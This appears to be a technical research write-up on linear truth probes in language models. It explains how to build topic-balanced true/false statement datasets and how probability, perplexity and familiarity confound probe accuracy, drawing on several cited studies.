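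How well the probe works on other topics depends on the strength of the truth × topic component. If the truth component has length *g* and the truth × topic component, again at right angles to it, has length *s*, a difference-in-means probe trained on cities learns the sum of the two components. Measured from the midpoint between true and false, and up to a constant factor, a true city statement scores *g*² + *s*², and a true statement on a topic where the truth × topic component reverses scores *g*² − *s*². If *s* equals *g*, the second score is zero and the probe can't separate true from false statements on that topic, which is the case Marks describes. If *s* is half of *g*, the scores are 1.25*g*² and 0.75*g*², so the probe still scores true statements above false ones on the second topic, but by a smaller margin.

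His own results suggest that most combinations are weak. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, which it could not have done if truth × speaker had been as strong as truth. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was worse, as one would expect if truth × polarity is strong. The plots also suggest that most combinations are weak, since the presence of "not" showed up along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, while their XOR began to appear only around the sixth.

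A commenter on the XOR post suggested that combinations might exist because the model may compute one feature slightly differently depending on whether another is present. If this applies to topics, the shift from false to true could be a vector *c* for cities and a slightly different vector *e* for elements. Half their sum, (*c* + *e*)/2, is then the shared truth component, and half their difference, (*c* − *e*)/2, is a truth × topic component. On this view, such a component exists whenever two topics have even slightly different truth directions, so the useful question is how large it is.

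### Removing the directions that topics share

The evidence for topic-specific features comes from the experiment in which Bürger and colleagues removed the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions from the training activations. They projected the activations onto the space at right angles to both directions, which sets the components along them to zero. If the directions were the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, an activation of (3, 1, 2) would become (0, 0, 2).

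They then learned new truth directions from the projected activations and averaged the AUROC over ten random splits. True and false city statements could still be separated, but a direction learned from affirmative and negated city statements together failed on the other topics.

A small error in Bürger and colleagues' estimate of the general truth direction would not by itself explain the failure to transfer. Part of the direction would have survived the projection, and a probe could have used that part on other topics too. Negation did not help either, because a feature that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated city statements passes that control.

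When compound statements about cities were added, of the form "It is the case both that … and that …", the direction learned after the projection also separated compound statements on other topics. So the remainder contains some structure that compound statements share across topics as well as topic-specific structure, although the shared structure adds little to classification accuracy.

The experiment shows that topic-specific features exist, but not that they ruin an ordinary probe. The projection leaves a probe nothing else to use, and before it was applied, the direction learned from city statements transferred to scientific facts. A feature that exists only for cities is also less harmful than one that reverses on other topics, because outside cities it only adds noise to the score, which makes the ranking less accurate but doesn't reverse it.

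Bürger and colleagues also give topic-specific features as their reason for training on equal numbers of statements from each topic. If half the statements on every topic are true, a difference-in-means probe learns the general truth component plus a sum of the topic-specific ones, each weighted by its topic's share of the data. Their six affirmative datasets contain 3,167 statements, 47% of them about the locations of cities and only 5% about classes of animals. If the topic-specific components all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, training on cities alone leaves an unwanted component of length 1 in the probe's direction. Pooling all six datasets as they are reduces it to 0.54, and giving the topics equal shares reduces it to 0.41, so balancing helps, but most of the improvement comes from having several topics.

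### When one family is enough

A probe trained on one family of facts can still be very accurate on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and their opposites, then tested them on Spanish translations. Accuracy was above 95% in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B with all three methods they tried (difference in means, logistic regression and CCS). The sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words have almost nothing in common, so a feature that works only for numbers could not have produced this result. In these models, the component that the two topics share must be strong compared with any component specific to numbers.

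The Spanish translations are a fairly easy test, however. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to recognise likely text, with no labels for truth, were also accurate on them, because the true translations are much more probable than the false ones. The intervention results are also a reason for caution, since the difference-in-means direction from the same numerical comparisons moved the 13B model's answers on false translations by only 0.26.

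Marks and Tegmark needed other topics to find out that their number probes transferred. Held-out number comparisons could not have shown this, just as held-out city statements cannot show whether a probe detects truth in general or only truth about cities. A high score on affirmative and negated city statements does rule out explanations based on names alone, close association alone or the word "not" alone. But a probe that had learned only a city-specific feature could get the same score. Testing it on a second topic would expose the problem, and the second dataset can be small, as Bürger and colleagues' set of element symbols has only 186 affirmative statements.

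## Building a dataset in which every topic is half true

A second topic is useful for training a probe as well as for testing it, as long as it doesn't bring a new shortcut with it. In a well-built dataset, knowing a statement's topic, its answer word or whether it contains "not" gives a classifier no help in guessing whether the statement is true. Researchers can get close to this in seven steps:

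1. Choose topics whose facts the language model knows.
2. Remove ambiguous facts.
3. Write a true and a false version of each remaining fact, such as "The city of Lima is in Peru" and "The city of Lima is in Kenya".
4. Choose the false answers so that each answer word ("Peru", "Kenya") occurs as often in false statements as in true ones.
5. Add the negation of every statement, with the opposite label.
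6. Include the same number of statements for every combination of topic, polarity and truth.
7. Record the topic, template and underlying fact of every statement.

Deleting an answer after step 4 can unbalance topics. Without Lima, for example, "Peru" would be one true statement short and "Kenya" one false statement short. A researcher who has to shrink a topic in step 6 should therefore remove whole facts and then choose the false answers again.

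### Facts the model knows

A label is useful only if the model has the information it is based on. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of the false statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A model that never encountered Bissau in training has nothing in its activations that corresponds to the label. To imitate such gaps in knowledge, they wrote statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, so a confident score is not evidence that the model knows the fact.

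A topic that suits one model may not suit another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* measured how far apart true and false statements lie at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. In Llama-2-7B, this separation peaked clearly for only one of the six topics, Spanish translations. The model could still know the facts in the other five without separating true statements from false ones in this way, but the result suggests that those topics might add mostly noise.

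Models often favour one answer when asked whether a statement is true, so filtering with this seemingly more direct check can unbalance a topic. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" too often. Dropping each statement it got wrong would remove mainly true statements and leave the topic mostly false. It is safer to filter by fact, keeping both the true and false versions if the model gives the true one a higher probability of being true than the false one, and dropping both otherwise.

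Ambiguous facts need a separate check. For their city statements, Marks and Tegmark left out city-states, cities that shared a name with another city on the list, and cities outside a list of widely recognised countries. Their true statements still include "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", although Russia has controlled Sevastopol since 2014. A test set that they adapted from earlier work keeps only claims on which human labelers agreed, but it still includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labeled true.

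### Two versions of each fact

Writing a true and a false version of every fact makes half the statements true within each topic and within any other grouping of the facts, such as by continent or century, even one nobody thought of. Marks and Tegmark used this method for a test set of about 32,000 statements, in which each fact has a true version ("Michel Denisot spoke the language French") and a false one ("Michel Denisot spoke the language Russian").

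Asking for equal numbers of true and false statements is a weaker condition than making every topic half true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception detection, tested whether the kind of fact in the training data affects a probe. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for categories of factual statements, each with 100 true and 100 false, and obtained eleven alternative training sets. This balances each category but not the subjects within it. For example, a category of comparisons could have mostly true statements about planets and mostly false ones about animals.

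After step 5, each fact has two true and two false statements. A random split can separate these statements, which can push a probe's accuracy below chance, as in the earlier example of "India". Keeping all four on the same side of the split prevents this, which is one reason to record the underlying fact in step 7.

### Matching the answer words

Even when a dataset has a true and a false version of each fact, an answer word can predict the label. Marks and Tegmark's 1,496 city statements cover 748 cities. Suppose 150 of those cities were in China and the other 598 were spread evenly over 49 countries. If a researcher picked each false country uniformly at random, "China" would appear in 150 true statements and only about 12 false ones. A statement ending in "China" would be true 93% of the time.

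To avoid this, Marks and Tegmark drew each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements. China would then have a 20% chance of being drawn instead of 2%, and would appear in about 122 false statements. The balance is close but not exact, because a false statement about a Chinese city can't name China, so a statement ending in "China" would still be true 55% of the time.

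To write the false statements, a researcher can list the true country of every city, shuffle the list, and swap entries until no city is paired with its own country. Each country then occurs exactly as often in false statements as in true ones. This works unless a single answer accounts for more than half the facts. If 60% of the inventors in a dataset had lived in the United States, for example, the researcher would have to remove some of them.

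Adding negations also balances the words, but only across affirmative and negated statements together. If 150 true and 122 false statements place a city in China, their negations would add 122 true and 150 false statements, for a total of 272 each. Within either group, "China" would still predict the label slightly, which matters to anyone who trains or tests on affirmative statements alone.

For some topics, the researcher has no false answer to choose. Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" comparisons contain every ordered pair of 45 numbers, which makes 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements. Ninety-nine is the largest of these numbers, so all 44 statements that begin with it are true. Only the opposite comparisons can balance them, because the 44 statements that begin "ninety-nine is smaller than" are all false.

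### Filling every combination

Negations can also hide an imbalance. Suppose a researcher has 400 true and 100 false statements about cities and negates them all. The negated set has 100 true and 400 false statements, so half of the combined 1,000 statements are true. But a classifier that answers "true" unless a statement contains "not" is right 80% of the time. Step 6 therefore balances true and false statements within each combination of topic and polarity. With six topics there are 24 combinations of topic, polarity and truth, and each should have the same number of statements.

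The counts in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's data show how close a real dataset can get, leaving aside the statements about invented things:

| Topic | Affirmative, true | Affirmative, false | Negated, true | Negated, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 1,392 | 1,358 | 1,376 | 1,374 |
| Uses of medicines | 1,522 | 1,419 | 1,439 | 1,523 |
| Word definitions | 1,269 | 1,223 | 1,251 | 1,257 |

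A rule that uses only topic and polarity would choose the more common label in each of the six topic–polarity groups. It would be right for 8,339 of the 16,403 statements (50.8%), so small differences between the counts do almost no harm.

### Half-true conjunctions

Statements joined by "and" need a different calculation, because a conjunction is true only if both parts are. If each part were true half the time, independently of the other, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. For half of them to be true, each part must be true with a probability *p* such that *p*² = 1/2, so *p* = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Marks and Tegmark used this rule for conjunctions of city statements, and Bürger and colleagues extended it to five other topics. The four possible combinations then have these shares:

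| First part | Second part | Conjunction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 50.0% |
| true | false | false | 20.7% |
| false | true | false | 20.7% |
| false | false | false | 8.6% |

For statements joined by "or", Marks and Tegmark made each part true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), so that both parts, and therefore the whole statement, are false half the time.

The rule keeps the truth values of the two parts independent. Pairing true statements with true ones and false with false would also make half the conjunctions true, but a probe could then classify every conjunction from its last part alone.

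Choosing the parts' truth values independently weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. Under the 1/√2 rule, a probe that uses only the last part correctly classifies all the true conjunctions (50% of the dataset), the false ones where only the last part is false (20.7%), and those where both parts are false (8.6%), for an accuracy of 79%. A probe that scores 80% on such conjunctions may therefore have learned nothing about how the two parts combine.

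No choice of probabilities can bring this figure down to 50%. Half of the conjunctions have at least one false part, so one of the two positions must hold a false statement in at least 25% of all conjunctions, and a probe that reads only that position will score at least 75%. Bürger and colleagues reached the corresponding minimum for most of their "or" statements. Each of these places a city in one of two countries, for example Korla in either Azerbaijan or Russia. At most one country is correct, and their order is random, so a probe that reads only the last part scores 75%.

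### What equal shares cost

Combining existing datasets usually gives topics of different sizes. Bürger and colleagues' six affirmative datasets contain 3,167 statements, nearly half of them about cities. Sampling equally from each topic limits every topic to 164 statements, the size of the smallest. This keeps 6 × 164 = 984 statements and discards 69% of the data.

| Topic | Statements | Share of the pool | Kept with equal sampling | Weight per statement |
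|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 1,496 | 47% | 11% | 0.35 |
| Spanish translations | 354 | 11% | 46% | 1.49 |
| Element symbols | 186 | 6% | 88% | 2.84 |
| Animal classes | 164 | 5% | 100% | 3.22 |
| Inventors | 406 | 13% | 40% | 1.30 |
| Scientific facts | 561 | 18% | 29% | 0.94 |

Dropping the two smallest topics would raise the limit to 354 and the total to 1,416, but a difference-in-means probe would then average out less of the topic-specific features. If these features are equally strong and at right angles to one another, as assumed earlier, the unwanted component of the probe's direction would have length 0.50 with four topics and 0.41 with six. More statements per topic would reduce random noise but not this component.

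Weighting keeps all the data. Each statement about cities counts for 0.35 and each about animal classes for 3.22, so every topic has the same total weight. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of a statement. Here it gives about 1,874, nearly twice the 984 statements that equal sampling keeps. If the noise is similar across topics, a difference-in-means direction will be about 28% less noisy with weighting than with equal sampling.

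Weighting can also correct an uneven mix of true and false statements. If a topic has 400 true and 100 false statements, discarding 300 true ones leaves 200 statements. Weighting the true ones by 0.625 and the false ones by 2.5 instead gives an effective sample size of 320. The 100 false statements then carry half the total weight, so any quirk they share influences the probe more than it would in the unweighted data.

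Weighting topics can fail completely with logistic regression. When a flat boundary separates all the true statements from all the false ones, logistic regression without a penalty on large coefficients gradually approaches the boundary with the widest gap, as Marks and Tegmark note. Only the statements closest to that boundary determine its position, so weighting eventually makes no difference. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 3,167 statements, a separating boundary almost always exists. A researcher who wants to weight topics should therefore use a substantial penalty or a difference-in-means probe.

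Bürger and colleagues sampled the same number of statements from each topic, but repeated their training 20 times with different random samples and reported the average accuracy. Twenty samples of 164 would include about 90% of the city statements at least once. Averaging the resulting directions would recover much of what is lost by training on a single sample.

### A model of the activations

Bürger and colleagues describe each activation as a sum of three terms. Write τ for a statement's truth (+1 if true, −1 if false) and *s* for its polarity (+1 if affirmative, −1 if negated). The activation *a* is then approximately

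*a* ≈ μ + τ · *g* + τ · *s* · *q*,

where μ is the mean activation for the topic, *g* is the general truth direction and *q* is the polarity-sensitive direction. Affirmative and negated statements on the same topic have separate means. For an affirmative statement, the two truth terms add up to τ(*g* + *q*), and for a negated one to τ(*g* − *q*).

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that the city statements had these averages:

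| City statements | Average activation | Mean for the polarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (7, 6) | (5, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Affirmative, false | (3, 4) | (5, 5) | (−2, −1) |
| Negated, true | (7, 0) | (5, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Negated, false | (3, 2) | (5, 1) | (−2, 1) |

The first number in the last column depends only on truth, and the second changes sign when "not" is added. The equation fits exactly if *g* = (2, 0) and *q* = (0, 1).

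Real activations never fit the equation exactly, so Bürger and colleagues chose *g* and *q* by least squares, which minimises the total squared distance between the actual and predicted activations. Let *d*₁ be the mean activation of the true affirmative statements minus that of the false ones, averaged over topics, and let *d*₂ be the same difference for negated statements. When every combination of topic, polarity and truth has the same number of statements, the least-squares solution is *g* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/4 and *q* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/4. In the example, *d*₁ is (4, 2) and *d*₂ is (4, −2), which gives the same *g* and *q* as before.

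The strength of the two directions depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues fitted them at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the truth-related variance each one explained. At layer 7, *q* explained about 38% and *g* about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 33%, and in later layers *g* explained more than *q*. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions describe a transitional stage in the model's processing. Negated statements therefore matter most in datasets for probes on early layers, where a probe trained without them would learn mainly *q*.

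### Subtracting the topic mean

Before fitting, Bürger and colleagues group the activations by topic and polarity and subtract each group's mean from the activations in it. This removes whatever all the statements in a group have in common, including their subject and their template. Poulis and colleagues subtract a single mean for the whole training set. If the training set covered several topics, this would leave the differences between topics in place.

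Subtracting topic means does not make balance unnecessary, because the mean of an unbalanced topic contains some of the truth signal. Take affirmative statements, with *t* = *g* + *q*, and suppose true ones lie at *m* + *t* and false ones at *m* − *t*. If 80% of the statements on a topic are true, their mean is *m* + 0.8*t* − 0.2*t* = *m* + 0.6*t*. After the subtraction, true statements lie at 0.4*t* and false ones at −1.6*t*. The direction from false to true is unchanged, but zero is not halfway between the two groups.

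With a threshold at zero, the true statements are now much too close to the boundary. Suppose noise limits a probe to 95% accuracy when half the statements are true. On the topic with 80% true statements, it would classify about a quarter of the true statements as false, and its accuracy would drop to about 80%. If every statement on the topic were true, subtracting the mean would remove the truth signal completely, and the probe would classify about half of them as false.

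Some differences between topics survive even in a balanced dataset. A topic-specific feature changes with the label inside its topic, so subtracting the topic's mean does not cancel it. The subtraction also does not make the topics equally noisy. If a topic is a mixture, like the scientific facts in this collection, subtracting a single mean does not remove the differences between astronomy and biology.

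On a new topic, a probe that relies on this method needs a sample of statements to estimate the mean. The sample needs no labels, but about half of it should be true, which can't be checked without labels. A small sample can also be unbalanced by chance. Among 25 statements drawn from a balanced topic, the share of true ones typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points, which shifts the estimated mean by 0.2*t*. A probe that has to judge a single sentence has no sample to estimate the mean from.

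The alternative is to use a threshold from the training topics, but this can fail even when the direction is right. When Bürger and colleagues left cities out of training, their general truth direction ranked the city statements perfectly. Their classifier still labeled about 200 false statements as true, its only errors on this topic, because the threshold that suited the other topics was wrong for cities. Affirmative and negated statements also needed slightly different thresholds, so the classifier estimates each statement's polarity and adjusts for it.

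### Fixed or varied wording

The remaining choice is how many ways to phrase each fact. With one template per topic, the wording doesn't indicate whether a statement is true, because true and false statements differ only in the names they contain. Little else varies within the topic, so the truth signal is easy to see. In Marks and Tegmark's fixed-template datasets, true and false statements separate along the two directions in which the larger models' activations vary most.

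The drawback is that each topic then has its own template. If a probe trained on "The city of X is in Y" fails on "The Spanish word X means Y", the cause could be the new topic or the new wording. Real text also rarely repeats one sentence pattern hundreds of times. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) examined ten models and concludes that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance". If so, a probe trained on only one phrasing may misclassify the same fact when it is worded differently.

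For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used claims with varied wording. They asked Gemini-3-Pro to write true claims of four kinds (definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction) and then to make each one false by adding "not", using an opposite, changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. After removing poor or ambiguous claims by hand, they had about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind.

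Every false claim in this design has a true partner on the same subject, which balances the topics. But the method of making claims false introduces a shortcut. For example, the researchers negated the true claim "Peter Pan can fly" to get the false claim "Peter Pan cannot fly", without making a matching set of true negations. If a third of the false claims contained "not" and none of the true ones did, a rule based only on the word "not" would be 67% accurate. The real figure may be lower, since some true claims also contain "not". Ying and colleagues argue that using several methods makes such shortcuts less likely, though they acknowledge that text written by a model may contain misleading features. Negating the false claims too, as in step 5, would remove the "not" shortcut.

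They also plotted the activations and found true and false claims mixed together along the directions of greatest variance, which they take as a sign of good control. This rules out only large differences between the two groups. A feature like the presence of "not" could lie along a direction with less variance, and a probe could still use it.

A compromise is to use several fixed templates for each topic and put every claim, true or false, into all of them. "The city of Lima is in Peru" could also appear as "Peru is the country that contains the city of Lima", which changes the final word from the country to the city. Half the statements in each template would still be true, and a researcher could train on some templates and test on others without changing the topic. Step 7 also records the template so that researchers can test a change of wording separately from a change of subject.

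## Probable and familiar text within a topic

On most topics, a language model gives true statements higher probabilities than false ones. Balancing true and false statements within each topic doesn't remove this correlation. A probe that measured only how predictable a sentence was would separate "The city of Lima is in Peru" from "The city of Lima is in Kenya", and would do much the same for statements about elements, inventors and Spanish words. Adding more topics reduces a probe's reliance on topic-specific features, but not on probability, because true statements are more probable on most topics.

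### Log probability and perplexity

Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The log probability of a statement with tokens *u*₁ to *u*ₙ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities its tokens received:

log *P* = Σ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*₁ … *u*ᵢ₋₁).

Perplexity turns this sum into an average per token and reverses the direction of the scale, so that low values mean predictable text:

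PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) · log *P*).

If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10 regardless of length.

Suppose a model gives "Peru" a probability of 0.8 and "Kenya" 0.001 after "The city of Lima is in". The words before the answer are the same, so the log probabilities of the two statements differ by ln(0.8/0.001), or about 6.7. If each statement has eight tokens, the false one has 2.3 times the perplexity of the true one. With 40 tokens and the same answer probabilities, the ratio would be only 1.2.

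Marks and Tegmark correlated the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives each statement with whether the statement is true. The last two columns below convert their correlations into a gap and an accuracy, assuming that log probabilities follow a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false statements. The gap is the difference between the average log probabilities of true and false statements, in standard deviations. The accuracy is for a classifier that labels a statement true if its log probability is above the midpoint between those averages.

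| Statements | Correlation | Gap | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 3.2 | 95% |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 6.1 | 99.9% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | −1.6 | 21% |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | −3.9 | 3% |

The sign changes because "not" has little effect on which answer the model predicts. After "The city of Paris is not in", France is still the most probable country. Probability may therefore be the reversing feature that Marks and Tegmark describe as close association.

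Negation does not cancel the link completely. On equal numbers of affirmative and negated city statements, the rule would average 58%, even with a separate threshold for each group. On the Spanish translations, it would average 51%.

### A control without facts

To test whether their probes detected only probable text, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset with no true or false statements. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. One passage labelled likely ends with "latent demand outlook for", and one labelled unlikely ends with "I have installed python 3.7 together". A probe trained on these labels learns to recognise likely endings.

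Such probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text. The general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found supports this conclusion, because it correctly ranks negated statements, which probability ranks backwards.

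A probe trained only on affirmative statements could still rely on a mixture of truth and probability. The control may also miss part of the problem, because a model may represent different kinds of predictability along different directions. Predicting "for" after "outlook" takes knowledge of English, whereas predicting "Peru" takes knowledge of geography.

The intervention tests are less clear. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, the difference-in-means direction for likely text moved LLaMA-2-70B's answers on false Spanish translations towards true by 0.68, more than the 0.58 for the direction from plain city statements. But it moved answers on true translations towards false by only 0.27, compared with 0.89 for the city direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likely-text direction works because truth and probability are so closely linked in these translations. All of their reported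 intervention results come from Spanish translations, which would then be a poor test of whether a direction represents truth.

Later work has not settled the matter. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes that transfer well to other datasets, but says the probes may track something other than belief, such as coherence or likelihood.

Familiarity is a broader version of the same confounder. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares true and false statements with statements about fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and about invented names, as in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's data. The invented names have roughly the same pairs of neighbouring letters as real or fictional ones. Across 21 models and three topics, the words that completed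 true statements had the highest average probability, followed by those that completed false statements, then statements about fiction, then statements about invented names. Dies and colleagues use this probability as a stand-in for familiarity, which nobody can observe directly without access to a model's training text.

### False statements with low perplexity

Another approach is to change the false statements. Servedio and colleagues rebuilt five of Azaria and Mitchell's topics so that the false statements were about as predictable as the true ones. Their procedure has four steps:

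1. Take a true statement, such as "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", and write a version with every other symbol in the table.
2. Compute the perplexity of each version with the model under study, and drop the fact unless the true version is among the lowest 10%.
3. Keep the false versions whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
4. Draw one of these at random, favouring those with lower perplexity.

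For tantalum, the original false symbol was Cs and the new one is Tm. Each model needs its own dataset because perplexity differs between models. The resulting datasets contain 1,570 statements for LLaMA-2-7B and 1,602 for OPT-6.7b, and half the statements in each topic are true.

The table below shows how well probes trained on the original data do on the original statements and on the new ones. For each model, it uses the layer with the best average, which is layer 16 for LLaMA-2-7B and layer 20 for OPT-6.7b.

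| Topic | LLaMA-2-7B, original | LLaMA-2-7B, new | OPT-6.7b, original | OPT-6.7b, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7% | 89.4% | 81.2% | 73.1% |
| Inventions | 88.5% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 62.3% |
| Elements | 70.1% | 68.0% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Animals | 78.8% | 58.4% | 62.1% | 50.8% |
| Companies | 86.7% | 77.7% | 81.6% | 75.0% |
| Average | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 64.8% |

The average fell by about 9 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 7 for OPT-6.7b. The animals topic fell the most, which makes sense because its original false statements included text as improbable as a flying zebra. For LLaMA-2-7B, the drop on animals was 20 points, well beyond the standard error of nearly 5 points that comes from having only 116 statements.

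Probability can't explain the remaining accuracy. Step 3 sets no lower limit, and the new false statements often have lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that tracked only probability should have scored about 50% or lower. Servedio and colleagues take the results as support for Azaria and Mitchell's claim that activations contain information about truth.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret because the procedure also changes which facts are in the test. Step 2 removes facts the model probably hasn't learned, and step 3 removes those it predicts with the highest probability. In an eight-token statement with a one-token answer, a perplexity ratio limit of 1.1 means the true answer can be at most 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times as probable as the false one. Since the two probabilities can't total more than 1, the true answer's probability can be at most about 0.68. The new test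 may therefore be harder partly because the model assigns lower probabilities to the true answers.

Training probes on the new statements, as well as testing on them, made little difference at the same layers. The average rose to 76.9% for LLaMA-2-7B and fell to 64.0% for OPT-6.7b. These probes had less than a third as much training data. At LLaMA-2-7B's four later layers, however, probes trained on the original data did at least as well as those trained on the new statements.

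### Statements from the model's own answers

Servedio and colleagues also collected true and false statements generated by the models. They asked a model each question from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, ten times and had GPT-4o mini check the answers against the official ones. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. One question produced "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur" (true) and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere" (false). Each question therefore has nearly equal numbers of true and false statements, and the model readily produces both kinds.

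Accuracy was much lower on these statements, even for probes trained on the same kind of data. The best average across layers was 59.4% for LLaMA-2-7B and 58.3% for OPT-6.7b. TriviaQA groups its questions by quiz website instead of by subject. Across the 14 websites, accuracy at LLaMA-2-7B's best layer ranged from 53.8% to 65.4%, and adjusting the threshold did not help on average.

Besides the change in predictability, the wording is freer, the subjects are more mixed, and GPT-4o mini may have marked some answers incorrectly. More importantly, a model that gets a question right half the time may encode the right answer but sometimes output a wrong one, as Servedio and colleagues assume, or it may be choosing at random between two candidates. In the second case, there may be little information about truth for a probe to find.

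In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated wrong answers by cause. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. For an obscure person, it might name a city unconnected to them. To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if blocking changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers.

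They then trained classifiers to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors | LLaMA-3-8B, other errors | Mistral-7B-v0.3, associated errors | Mistral-7B-v0.3, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

For associated errors, the probability of the answer scores about 0.5, no better than chance, and the probe loses most of its advantage over chance, scoring 0.69 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. But the probe still outperforms probability, so it must be using something else too. The probe used the last layer, whereas Servedio and colleagues got their best results on table-based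 statements from earlier layers, so a probe on a middle layer might do better.

### Making true statements less familiar

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* approaches the problem from the other side, by making both true and false statements less like training text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* covers ten models and four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three collections of questions, with each question joined to a candidate answer. The changes were:

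- one to five typing errors per statement;
- stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters;
- an unusual word order, like that of the film character Yoda;
- negation, with the labels reversed;
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

The researchers measured the average perplexity of each altered dataset and the AUROC of three methods on it: a linear probe, a nonlinear probe, and P(True). For P(True), they asked the model whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. On Azaria and Mitchell's unaltered statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

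AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The paper summarises each fall as the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these statements, the slope was −0.46 for the linear probe, −0.43 for the nonlinear probe and −0.64 for P(True). With the nonlinear probe, the slope ranged across models from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. The paper calls these slopes standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1. The slopes are therefore useful for comparisons but don't show how many points of AUROC were lost.

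The fall was steepest on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The results for individual topics, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the nonlinear probe, vary widely:

| MMLU topic | AUROC, original text | Slope | Perplexity, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 15.4 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 16.0 |
| High school geography | 0.80 | −0.48 | 15.2 |
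| High school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 8.5 |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 5.0 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 15.2 |

World history and geography start with similar AUROCs, but world history's falls about four times as steeply. Its items are about twelve times as long as geography's, and according to the paper, topics with very long items tend to be less robust. Virology's AUROC appears stable only because it started close to chance.

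Professional medicine has the lowest perplexity of all the MMLU topics but the steepest slope. This is evidence against the idea that exposure to a subject in training makes a model's representation of it robust, since the topics with the lowest perplexity should then hold up best. Perplexity also doesn't explain the effect of translation, which hardly raised perplexity but lowered AUROC more than the other changes did.

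### A fault in the probe or in the model

The researchers retrained their probes on each altered version of the text, so the drops in performance do not come from applying an old probe to new wording. They conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. The negation results support using retraining to distinguish brittle knowledge from a probe that fails on new wording. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements, but the retrained probes did as well on them as on the originals. The information was available in the activations, and the earlier probes had learned the wrong direction.

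A retrained probe can still fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. The researchers chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, although a model might need more layers to process noisy text. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, they tested no layers between the 28th and the eighth from the end. This model's slope was the steepest with the nonlinear probe (−1.53) but only −0.37 with P(True), which suggests that the model could still correctly classify many of the statements that the probe got wrong. Some alterations may also have made labels wrong, since a typing error in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" can make the statement false.

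With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, P(True) fell more steeply than either probe, so the model's own judgements were affected too. Restricting MMLU to questions that the model answered correctly in their original form did not flatten the slope. The fault therefore seems to lie in both the probe and the model, in proportions that vary with the model and the alteration.

Comparing three results on the same reworded statements would help to locate the fault:

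| Probe trained on the original wording | Probe retrained on the new wording | Model's own answers | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | works | correct | The original probe depends on the wording |
| fails | fails | correct | The probe reads the wrong layer or token, or has the wrong form |
| fails | fails | wrong | The model does not recover the fact from this wording |

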